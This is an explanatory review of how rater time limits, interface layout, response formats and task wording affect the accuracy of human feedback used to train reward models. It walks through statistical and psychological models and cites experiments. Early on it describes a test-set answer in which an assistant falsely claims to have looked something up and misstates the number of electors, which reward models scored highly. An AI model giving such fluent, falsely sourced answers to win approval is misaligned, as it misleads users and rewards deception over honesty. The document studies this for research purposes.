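# How time limits, interface design and task wording affect the accuracy of human feedback on AI outputs

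## What do raters do when they judge AI outputs, and how is their accuracy measured?

Human feedback on a language model consists of people's recorded judgments of its answers. Developers use these judgments to train and test models. The raters who supply them are contractors, crowdworkers from platforms such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and sometimes specialists. Someone else chooses the conditions raters work under, such as the minutes allowed per item, the page layout and the wording of the question. Any of these can change a rater's judgment, and therefore what the model learns. Whether a change makes judgments better or worse depends on what counts as accurate, and much of this work has no answer key to check them against.

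### One comparison

In the basic task, a rater sees a prompt (the request put to the model) and two answers, and picks the better answer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from a test set that researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote. The prompt is a request for help understanding US presidential elections. In the first answer, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the second, it claims to have looked the matter up and explains the Electoral College fluently, but it gives the number of electors as 270. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win.) The researchers count the first answer as better because the second is misleading. A rater who checks the number can see why, but one who skims may well pick the second answer.

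The rater's choice becomes a label. In Bai and colleagues' interface, raters chatted with a model, chose between two possible answers at each of its turns, and continued the conversation from their choice. They could also mark how strongly they preferred it. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest as either-or choices of equal weight. Other projects collect several comparisons at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

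People cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number. Training adjusts it until the answers raters chose tend to get higher numbers than those they rejected. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On the election example, Bai and colleagues' reward models scored the misleading answer much higher. The researchers note that a person wrote it, so it was probably unlike anything in the training data.

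### From choices to scores

Reward models commonly rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also gives an older form, in which each answer has a positive strength λ and A wins with probability λA / (λA + λB), as if each answer held λ tickets in a lottery. Setting λ equal to e raised to the power r, and dividing top and bottom by λA, gives the formula above. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The training penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual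 choice, so a label that contradicts a wide gap incurs a large penalty.

The formula assumes that each answer to a prompt has one score, the same for every rater, and that raters usually pick the higher-scoring answer but make random errors, more often when the scores are close. It has no terms for other influences, such as who the rater was, how long they had, or which answer was on the left, and it doesn't allow ties.

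The model also does not distinguish rater error from differences in taste. If 65 of 100 raters choose A, the fitted gap between A and B is about 0.62, whether all the raters lean towards A but sometimes choose B by mistake, or 65 firmly prefer A and 35 firmly prefer B.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) argues that RLHF in practice assumes judgments from different raters, wordings and contexts are interchangeable, so one label per comparison is enough. To test how firmly people hold such judgments, Wu had 50 participants choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. Some may have trusted the page, but the result suggests that not every label reflects a firm preference.

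### Accuracy, agreement and consistency

Label accuracy is the share of labels that match a gold label, the reference answer for the item. Agreement is how often different raters give the same label, whether or not it is correct. Consistency is how often a rater repeats their earlier label when the item comes back. Published work does not always distinguish these measures. For example, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on AI agents for dementia caregivers, reports a "pairwise accuracy" of 81.3% for an AI judge. This figure measures agreement, because it is the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same label as the majority of three raters.

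Raw agreement flatters raters, since two people who toss coins agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

*DeepSurvey* (2026) defines po as the observed agreement and pe as the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters judge 100 comparisons, each picks the left answer 50 times, and they agree on 70. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.40. If the left answer is nearly always better, and each rater picks it 90 times and they agree on 84, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.11, although the raters agree more often.

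*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) warns of this effect when one model wins most comparisons, and *Play Favorites* (2025) reports plain agreement alongside its chance-corrected figures for the same reason. Reporting both numbers is safest. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for example, pairs of people judging whether AI answers broke a given rule agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

Researchers less often measure whether raters repeat their own judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be changes to a tie rather than reversed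 preferences.

A rater can also be self-consistent and still disagree with other raters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, no score changed by more than one point, but judgments of meaning varied more between raters than judgments of form.

### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

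Raters can agree more often while becoming less accurate. Suppose that in 100 comparisons with a known right answer, the longer answer is right in 55. Two raters who read carefully are each right 70% of the time and, if their errors are independent, agree on 58% of items (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The project manager then halves the time allowed, or adds a line to the instructions about preferring "complete" answers, and both raters start picking the longer answer every time. They now agree on every item, kappa is 1, and each rater is perfectly consistent, but accuracy has dropped from 70% to 55%.

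Kappa corrects only for chance agreement, so it doesn't correct for agreement that arises because raters share a rule, such as preferring longer answers. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) proposes a simple check, correlating the texts' word counts with their ratings. A positive correlation shows that raters tend to favour longer texts, but not whether they are wrong to do so, since longer answers are sometimes better.

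The choice of items has a similar effect. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. A project can therefore raise its agreement rate by including more easy pairs, but *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a reward model learns only superficial patterns from such pairs. When the OpenAI researchers discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%, but this figure doesn't show whether discussion exposed mistakes or some people gave way.

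*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports an audit in which three raters gave identical labels on 70 of 100 items, with kappas between 0.67 and 0.77, and infers that the task is "objectively decidable rather than a matter of taste". That conclusion is too strong, because the raters all worked from the same protocol. Agreement at that level shows that people can apply the protocol consistently, but a flawed protocol could produce it too.

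### Where gold labels come from

The most reliable gold label is a known solution, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, the result of running a program's tests, or a fact that anyone can look up. It does not depend on other raters' opinions. Bai and colleagues noticed that their raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Clicking the links would have provided a gold label for that part of the judgment.

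Where no solution exists, projects turn to experts. For *Play Favorites*, a more experienced team relabelled 210 items, and the ordinary raters matched them 91% of the time on average. Both teams used the same guidelines, so this figure measures how well the raters had learned them but would not reveal a fault in the guidelines themselves. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) instead checks an expert against a panel of reviewers. The expert's label was among the reviewers' most common choices in 84.1% of cases, which the paper takes as evidence that the expert was not an outlier. Someone still has to judge whether the expert noticed something the panel missed in the other 16%.

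The third option is the majority view of a careful panel, but a single vote can decide it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives an example in which a bride-to-be writes about her dread of shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary attributes to her a doubt she never states. The other is accurate but misses the post's main point. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. Raters can check whether a summary misstates the post, but they have no such check for how heavily a misstatement should weigh against a missed point.

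Agreement between raters can be weak even when a study uses many of them. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers scored 900 AI answers. Each person's scores matched the average of the others only weakly, with an alpha (a relative of kappa that suits numerical scores) of 0.320. The researchers call crowdworkers "not a source of ground truth". When they inspected cases where crowdworkers and an AI judge disagreed, they tended to agree with the AI judge. They suspected that the crowdworkers lacked knowledge or had spent too little time.

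None of these references works for matters of taste. If someone prefers a brief answer to a chatty one, no solution or expert can show that they are wrong, and a panel can only report what other people prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged answers to their own past questions, written with or without details from their lives, and no outsider could have corrected them. For such items, researchers can measure whether a label matches what the same person says on another day, or whether it predicts what a specified group of users would choose. Both are worth measuring, but neither is accuracy in the sense that applies to a factual question such as the number of electors.

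### The 63% figure for HH-RLHF

Bai and colleagues collected about 160,000 comparisons, which became the basis of HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), a public dataset that other researchers often use as a reference. The person holding the conversation labeled each comparison. Later papers sometimes misreport the 63% figure that is often cited for this dataset. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, presents it as the rate at which Anthropic's raters agreed with one another.

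Bai and colleagues reported "poor average agreement (about 63%)" between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers. The figure comes from about 320 examples, so sampling error alone is roughly five percentage points either way. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward models scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. They had selected raters by spot-checking their writing, not the quality of their labels. The comparable figure from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* is about 73%.

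If the researchers were always right, their 63% agreement with the raters means the raters were right 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, each was right about 75% of the time, since 0.755² + 0.245² is 0.63. Where the items were matters of taste, the agreement rate doesn't measure accuracy. Using the raters' labels as a gold standard is risky, because a rater who reproduced the researchers' judgments perfectly would score 63% on that sample.

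Newer relabelling has not produced closer agreement. Wu's participants matched the dataset's labels 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), two raters from a graduate computer science course judged each of 720 items and could answer "no preference". They gave the same label 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. Agreement rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with any choice.

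### What a majority vote can repair

Having more raters judge each comparison can improve accuracy, but how much depends on how often they make the same errors. Suppose each rater is right 65% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of three raters is then right 72% of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.65³, or 0.275) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.65² × 0.35, or 0.444). With five raters, the figure is 76%. If all the raters make the same errors on the same items, for instance by picking the longer answer, extra votes don't improve accuracy.

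Real items probably fall in between. The middle column below shows a hypothetical case in which raters are right 80% of the time on seven items in ten, and 30% of the time on the other three because something about those answers misleads people. Their average accuracy is still 65%.

| Raters voting | Independent errors | Three items in ten misleading | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
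| 3 | 72% | 69% | 65% |
| 5 | 76% | 71% | 65% |

In the middle case even a very large crowd settles at 70%, because on the misleading items the majority is reliably wrong.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, single raters matched the researchers' labels 72% of the time, and the most common label among three raters matched 77% of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent and the researchers' labels always correct, the most common label would have matched 81% of the time. Errors shared among raters may explain the gap, but so may errors in the researchers' labels, since the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Allowing for that much noise in their labels lowers the prediction to about 78%.

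Despite the gain, the project usually collected one label per comparison so it could cover more comparisons. It paid raters by the hour, so three quick labels would have cost the same as one label that a rater spent three times as long on.

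## Does more time per comparison make a label more accurate?

Whether slower labels are worth paying for depends on how much the extra time improves accuracy, which varies a lot between items. Extra time helps raters who are still gathering useful evidence, but it doesn't help those who have no way of finding any, and it can make labels less accurate when the available evidence is misleading. A model from psychology makes these differences clearer.

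### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model assumes that a person choosing between two options gathers evidence until they have enough to decide. The evidence is a running total that starts at zero and changes by an average of v per unit of time, with random noise added. The person picks one option if the total reaches a and the other if it reaches −a. The rate v, called the drift, is high when the difference between the options is easy to see. The threshold a represents the person's caution, since a higher threshold means they need more evidence before deciding.

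Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give formulas for the outcome. If the total drifts towards the right answer, and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, they are:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. At a drift of 0.5, a rater with a threshold of 1 is right 73% of the time and takes 0.92 time units on average. Doubling the threshold raises accuracy to 88% but more than triples the average time, to 3.05 units. A threshold of 3 raises accuracy to 95% and the average time to 5.43 units, so each further percentage point of accuracy takes more time than the last.

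When the drift is 0, the total wanders at random. The rater is right half the time whatever the threshold, and the mean decision time is a², so a cautious rater takes longer to guess but is no more accurate. In the example about US elections, the drift is close to 0 for a rater who doesn't know how many presidential electors there are and can't look it up, because rereading the wrong number doesn't reveal that it is wrong. The drift can also be negative, for instance if the misleading answer's fluency impresses the rater more than the other answer's honesty. More caution then makes the rater wrong more often.

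| Evidence available to the rater | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (v = 2) | 98% right, 0.48 time units | over 99.9% right, 1.00 units |
| Weak (v = 0.5) | 73% right, 0.92 units | 88% right, 3.05 units |
| None (v = 0) | 50% right, 1.00 units | 50% right, 4.00 units |
| Misleading (v = −0.5) | 27% right, 0.92 units | 12% right, 3.05 units |

The accuracy formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with 2av in place of the gap between two scores. A fitted gap therefore depends partly on how careful the raters were, which is reflected in their threshold, a. If their drift, v, were 0.5, their labels would give a gap of 1 with a threshold of 1 and a gap of 2 with a threshold of 2, even though their opinion of the answers would be the same.

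On items of taste there is no right answer for the total to drift towards. The drift then stands for how strongly a person prefers one answer, and extra caution buys consistency. With a drift of 0.5, a rater who judged the same pair twice would repeat their choice 61% of the time at a threshold of 1 and 79% of the time at a threshold of 2. (This assumes that their preference hasn't changed and that they don't remember their first choice.)

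A generous time budget may have no effect on accuracy, because raters may still stop as soon as they reach their usual threshold. A short budget may force them to answer before they reach it. If a rater has to answer at a fixed time T and picks whichever option is ahead, accuracy is Φ(v√T), where v is the drift and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a drift of 0.5, accuracy is 69% after 1 unit of time, 84% after 4 and 93% after 9.

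### When a limit cuts people off

A time limit lowers accuracy if it stops people from taking in what they are judging. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with photographs of dogs. The researchers recruited 30 people through Prolific, randomly assigned each to a viewing time of 100, 1,000 or 2,500 milliseconds, and taught them all to recognise ten breeds. To continue, participants had to identify at least 27 of 30 dogs correctly with no time limit. They then saw 250 test images, each for their assigned time, and could take as long as they liked to choose a breed after the image vanished.

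Average accuracy was 88.3% at 100 milliseconds, 97.8% at 1,000 and 96.0% at 2,500, after the researchers merged two breeds that participants found hard to tell apart. The shortest limit lowered accuracy most on difficult images. On 16 photographs in which the dog was small, accuracy was 68.8% at 100 milliseconds and 95.0% at 1,000.

The dip at 2,500 milliseconds is harder to interpret. Lim and colleagues suggest boredom, and four participants in that group complained about having to wait. But each group had only ten people, so one participant scoring 80% instead of 98% would be enough to explain the dip.

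Combining several people's labels removed most of the errors. The researchers repeatedly drew three participants from a group and kept an image only if a supermajority chose the same breed. The remaining labels were over 99.5% correct even at 100 milliseconds, but only 161 of the 250 images were kept, compared with 212 at 1,000 milliseconds and 203 at 2,500. Voting worked well here partly because there were nine wrong breeds to choose from, so two people who guessed wrong would often guess differently. A comparison of two AI answers has only one wrong choice, so hurried raters who make a mistake will all make the same one.

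### Two minutes with a 5,000-word story

Judging a long AI answer is more like reading than like recognising a dog. In 2021, Pang and colleagues released QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. To check the questions, they had some people read the whole text and gave others less than 90 seconds to search it for the answer.

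In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used these questions for an experiment that resembles a comparison. Judges saw a question with one right and one wrong answer. They had 90 seconds with the story, then 30 more seconds to choose. The 194 judges, recruited through Mechanical Turk, rotated through three versions of the task. One showed only the story, one added short extracts that hired writers had picked to support each answer, and one added both the extracts and the writers' arguments for each answer.

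In a pilot with 55 judges, the researchers set a limit of 60 seconds in the first round, raised it to 90 for half the questions in the next, and split the final round between 90 and 120. Accuracy rose only slightly from 60 to 90 seconds and was generally slightly lower at 120 than at 90. Longer limits helped most when judges had only the story. Judges in the main experiment gained about four points between their first ten and last ten questions, so comparing the pilot's first round directly with its last would confuse the effect of time with that of practice. Splitting the later rounds avoids most of this problem.

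The effect was small partly because the stories were long. At 250 words a minute, a judge can read about 5% of a 5,000-word story in 60 seconds and 10% in 120. Reading all of it would take 20 minutes. The pilot therefore compared two amounts of skimming, and it doesn't show how much a full reading would have helped.

Judges also had little financial reason to use extra time. In the main experiment, they earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer. A judge who is right 65% of the time and spends 60 seconds per question earns about 41 cents a minute. At 90 seconds per question, even a judge who is always right would earn only 37 cents a minute. Slowing down therefore reduced earnings as long as there were more questions to answer, and most judges stopped early. With the story alone, the median time was 69 of the 90 seconds.

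Better evidence improved accuracy more than longer time limits did. With the extracts, the median time fell to 54 seconds, while accuracy rose to between 72% and 74%, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answers. With the story alone, it was 63% to 70%. The drift-diffusion model predicts this pattern when the drift increases, because people reach a threshold sooner and are more likely to reach the correct one.

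The arguments did not improve accuracy. In the full version, judges were right 68% to 72% of the time and took a median of 57 seconds. Parrish and colleagues suggest that the arguments may have failed because the writers composed them separately, so neither argument addressed the other's weaknesses. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words.

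Judges' accuracy varied with how the wrong answer had been chosen. Parrish and colleagues chose each one because it had fooled at least three of the five hurried readers who checked that question for QuALITY, because people who read the whole story considered it the most tempting, or for both reasons. With only the story to go on, judges were right 70.2% of the time when the wrong answer met only the first criterion and 62.5% when it met only the second. The researchers have no compelling explanation for this difference. Chance may be part of it, because if five people guess at random among four options, there is a 31% probability that three or more choose the same wrong one. Some of the answers that fooled hurried readers may therefore never have been especially tempting.

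Spending longer on the same evidence doesn't necessarily make a label more accurate. In *Hear Me Out* (Roy, Balayn and colleagues, 2023), 49 participants judged whether passages were relevant to a search query, with some reading the passages and others listening to recordings. For passages of more than 120 words, listening took almost twice as long as reading, but listeners were no more accurate overall.

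### When a limit improved the judgments

Time limits made people more accurate in one set of experiments. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella et al., 2016), workers on the platform CrowdFlower judged whether documents were relevant to a query, with various time limits or none. Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, so accuracy here means agreement with professional editors. It was highest with 25 to 30 seconds per document.

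This doesn't fit a model in which people spend all the available time gathering evidence. Maddalena, in the doctoral thesis *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, suggests that allowing a lot of time may instead encourage distraction or attract lazy workers. Time limits could also help a project with a fixed team of raters if they keep people focused, but would help it little if they mainly deter lazy workers.

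A limit of 25 to 30 seconds was probably also enough for most people to finish reading, at least for documents of up to 1,000 words. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work in which people took about 10 seconds to judge a 100-word document and 25 seconds to judge a 1,000-word one.

These differences in what the limits interrupted explain much of the conflict between the results. At 100 milliseconds, participants lost sight of the dog before they had taken it in. Workers on the relevance task may mostly have lost time they would have wasted. The judges in the pilot couldn't have read the story under any of the limits, so changing the limit made little difference.

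None of these experiments asked people to compare answers from a language model, so the time limits that worked best in them don't transfer directly. Accuracy may level off early for a short answer that raters can check against what they already know, as it did for the photographs. Finding a single error in a long report is closer to the story task, and may take a rater many more minutes.

### What a quick label means

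The main crowdsourcing platforms record how long people take, even when a project sets no time limit. People sometimes choose a label within a few seconds because they are careless, and sometimes because the difference between the answers is obvious, so response time alone is an unreliable measure of quality.

In the drift-diffusion model, an accurate rater and a guessing rater can take nearly the same time. A rater with a threshold of 1 and a drift of 2 takes 0.48 time units on average and is right 98% of the time. A rater who finds no evidence and has a threshold of 0.7 takes 0.49 units on average and is right half the time. No cutoff on response time can separate them. Parrish and colleagues instead mixed in questions that anyone making an effort could answer within the limit, and they stopped giving work to the judges who got too many of these wrong, only 6.2% of the total.

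*Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015) looked at how accuracy varied with response time on a simpler task. Workers decided whether a web page described a name from a news article, for one cent per judgment. The data included 12,190 judgments from 74 workers in the United States and 11,205 from 25 workers in India. Overall, judgments were better when workers took more than 80 seconds but less than 1,500 in the American data or 600 in the Indian data. The clock ran from accepting the task to submitting it, so the longest times probably include breaks.

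Individual items showed a different pattern. The researchers examined 13 items that each had more than ten judgments and a page that matched the name. Slower workers were significantly more accurate on three items and significantly less accurate on two, while the other eight showed no clear trend. The samples are small, but 13 tests would produce fewer than one significant result on average if time and accuracy were unrelated.

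Venanzi and colleagues connect the trends to difficulty. "Southern Avenue" is an ambiguous name, and a worker might need to open the page to be sure. Workers can judge "Switzerland" at a glance, and in the Indian data the best judgments on it took between 5 and 20 seconds. A project that discarded every judgment made in under 80 seconds, because slower judgments were better overall, would lose the best judgments on "Switzerland".

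Their method for combining judgments, BCCTime, therefore estimates a separate time window for each item. For each worker, it estimates how likely they are to make a genuine attempt and how often they give each possible answer for each true label. The researchers assume that a genuine attempt falls inside the item's window and that its label depends on the true label and the worker's pattern of errors. They assume that labels from other attempts are unrelated to the truth. The method estimates all these quantities together, without using any correct answers. The researchers report classifications up to 11% more accurate than those of competing methods.

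BCCTime doesn't assume that slower labels are more accurate, which is consistent with the mixed trends. It does assume that genuine attempts at a task fall within a certain time window, and this could be a problem for complicated comparisons. If a rater spends 20 minutes checking a claim that everyone else skims, that time may fall outside the window, and the method would then give the label little weight.

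### Response time as a sign of preference strength

Other researchers use response time to estimate how strongly a person prefers the answer they chose. Dividing the formula for a person's average choice by the one for mean decision time gives a simple result:

v / a = (average choice) / (mean decision time)

Here a choice counts as 1 for one answer and −1 for the other. Consistent, fast choices imply a strong preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the same relation to train reward models.

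Response times add the most information when preferences are strong. With a threshold of 1, people with a drift of 2 choose the better answer 98.2% of the time, and those with a drift of 3 choose it 99.8% of the time. It would take many labels to tell these two rates apart, but the mean decision times, 0.48 and 0.33 units, differ by almost a third. With drifts of 0.1 and 0.3, the choice rates are easier to tell apart, at 55% and 65%, while the mean times differ by less than 3%. In Li and colleagues' analysis and experiments, response times likewise improved estimates for strong preferences and made little difference for weak ones.

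These calculations use decision time, but projects record total time, which includes reading. Li and colleagues assume that a person spends a constant amount of time taking in each question. Sawarni and colleagues note that this time may depend on the text in language tasks, and they designed their method to tolerate errors in estimating it. The problem could be large for AI answers. Reading two 400-word answers at 250 words a minute takes over three minutes, so a few seconds of hesitation at the end would add little to the total.

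*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of response times rather than the number of seconds. The method groups comparisons, for example by rater, and ranks those in each group from fastest to slowest. When the groups are by rater, a naturally slow rater's times are compared only with each other. The method then trains the reward model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one, with wider gaps for faster choices. With simulated response times, it matched standard training using 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

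The method worked less well with real response times. The researchers tested it on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between AI answers labeled by 227 crowdworkers, and grouped the comparisons by rater and text length. Response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in this data. Agreement among the four raters who judged each comparison was a much better signal. Ranking the comparisons by agreement improved the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over standard training. Using the raters' own ratings of preference strength added only 0.6 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

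Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that MultiPref's procedure obscured how long raters took to choose, because raters also spent time saying how strong their preference was, judging separate qualities such as truthfulness, and giving reasons. Response time might be more informative on a page with a single question. Using agreement instead requires several labels for each comparison, while response time can be recorded at no extra cost.

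### Why slow labels can be less accurate even when time helps

Response times are easier to get than experimental results, so people may be tempted to use them to decide how much time raters should have. Lim and colleagues also analysed an earlier dataset, CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 people labelled images with no time limit. Of these people, 2,425 spent longer on average on images they got wrong than on images they got right, and 118 did the reverse. The researchers infer that a time limit would reduce accuracy only slightly on images that take longer, because people may get them wrong however long they look.

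That may be true of some images, but the timing data don't show it. In a hypothetical project, half the comparisons offer clear evidence (a drift of 2), half offer weak evidence (a drift of 0.5), and every rater has a threshold of 1. The slower labels will tend to be less accurate because they come mostly from the difficult comparisons, where raters are right 73% of the time instead of 98%. If the raters became more cautious and doubled their threshold, they would take longer, and their accuracy on the difficult comparisons would rise to 88%. More time would therefore help a great deal, even though slower labels were less accurate in the original data.

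If the difficult half of the comparisons offered no evidence, slow labels would again look less accurate, but doubling the threshold would more than triple the average decision time and improve overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Response times would look similar in the two projects, but only raters in the first should get more time.

Differences between people can make it look as though more time produces more accurate labels. Roy and colleagues cite work by Scholer and colleagues, who found that people who enjoy demanding mental work took longer to judge documents and agreed more with experts. Giving other people the same amount of time wouldn't make them as interested in the task, so it might not make their labels as accurate.

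A lack of correlation is also hard to interpret. Parrish and colleagues found no relationship between judges' average time and their average accuracy, but some judges may have been quick because they were good at searching, and others because they weren't trying. A mix of the two could bring the overall correlation close to zero even if each judge would have been more accurate with more time.

In the simplest version of the drift-diffusion model, a rater's quick and slow answers to the same item are equally likely to be right. Any link between time and accuracy in that model must come from differences between items, between raters, or in how cautious a rater is from day to day. To find out whether allowing more time improves accuracy, researchers have to randomly assign different time limits to raters judging the same items, pay them in a way that makes the extra time worth using, and check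 that they use it.

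## Should raters compare two answers or score each one?

How raters use their time depends partly on whether they compare two answers or score each one separately. The two methods don't always lead to the same verdict.

### Five response formats

Choosing the better of two answers is the most common way to collect human feedback for training, according to *DxHF* (2025). Ordinary users sometimes do this too, as in ChatGPT's comparison mode, where they see two answers to one question and click the one they prefer (*Users as Annotators*, 2025). In a graded comparison, raters also say how large the difference is. Dsouza and Kovatchev, for example, let raters say whether the preferred answer was a little better or much better.

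In a Likert rating, the rater scores one answer at a time on a short scale, such as 1 to 7, using their own idea of what each number means.

In a ranking, the rater puts several answers in order. For *EditScore* (2025), experts ranked five AI-edited images at a time, and the researchers then split each ranking into pairs.

Best-worst scaling asks for less than a full ranking. The rater sees a few items, usually four, and picks only the best and the worst. As *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains, if A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. Two choices therefore settle five of the six pairs, and only the order of B and C remains unknown. Each item appears in several sets, and *You are an expert annotator* (2024) gives the usual formula for its score:

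score = (times best − times worst) / times shown

An item that appears in eight sets and is best in five and worst in one scores (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5.

| Format | What the rater holds in mind | What the label can express |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Two answers | Which is better |
| Graded comparison | Two answers, and a sense of what "much better" means | Which is better, and roughly by how much |
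| Likert rating | One answer, and a personal standard for each score | How good the answer is on that rater's scale |
| Ranking | Every answer in the set | The order of all the pairs |
| Best-worst scaling | Usually four answers | The order of five pairs out of six |

Rankings and best-worst sets yield more comparisons per minute of reading than pairs do. At 250 words a minute, a rater can read four 300-word answers in about five minutes, and picking the best and worst gives five ordered pairs. Reading two such answers takes about two and a half minutes and gives one. The five pairs aren't independent, though, because a rater who picks the wrong answer as best may get up to three of them wrong.

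In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) measured how positive or negative language is and found that best-worst scaling gave more reliable scores than a rating scale for the same number of labels. "Reliable" here means repeatable, not correct. Early language research with this format mostly used words and short phrases, which are much easier to compare four at a time than long answers.

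### Why raters' scales drift apart

Raters use the same numbers to mean different things. Suppose a lenient rater gives answer A a 6 and answer B a 5, while a strict rater gives them a 4 and a 2. Their scores differ, but both prefer A, so they would have given the same label in a direct comparison.

The difference in strictness does little harm here because each rater scored both answers. If the lenient rater had seen only B and the strict rater only A, B would have won by 5 to 4. Projects can reduce this risk by having the same people score every answer to a prompt, but a rater's standards may shift over time. *You are an expert annotator* notes that people may reinterpret part of a scale after seeing more examples. A rater might give a mediocre answer a 3 at first, but a 5 after seeing a run of terrible ones.

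Comparing two answers keeps the rater's standard from changing between them, because the rater judges both at once. It can also reveal a difference between answers that would get the same score. Suppose two answers explain how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both say to multiply by 1.8, but one then adds 32 and the other adds 30. A rater who doesn't remember the formula reads them on different days, finds both clear, and gives each a 5. When the rater sees them side by side, the contradiction is obvious. The rater recalls that water boils at 100°C, or 212°F, tries both formulas and chooses the first.

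However, a comparison can't show that both answers are bad. If one answer had said to add 30 and the other to add 35, the rater would still have had to choose one, and the label would look the same as one for two excellent answers. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same limitation, since adding 10 to every score wouldn't change its predictions.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts score 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. They took the order mainly from the comparisons, then placed it on the 1-to-5 scale using paintings on which the experts' scores agreed closely. As a check, they calculated the scores by two different methods, whose results differed by an average of 0.157 points with these reference paintings and 0.282 points without them.

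### Do ratings and comparisons give the same verdict?

In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover tested both methods on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen raters on Mechanical Turk scored the 1,000 answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared the answers in each pair, which the researchers call ranking, and could answer "equal". Four raters judged each answer and each pair, producing 6,000 labels for $1,000, or about 17 cents each. At the stated wage of $18 an hour, that pays for roughly 33 seconds per label.

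The researchers turned the ratings into preferences by counting the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner and equal scores as a tie. They then pooled the labels of three of the four raters in each format and checked whether the two formats gave the same verdict.

| Result for human raters | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict (including 13.3% on which both tied) | 40.6% |
| Ratings tied, but the comparison picked a winner | 27.5% |
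| Ratings picked a winner, but the comparison tied | 17.5% |
| The formats picked opposite winners | 14.2% |

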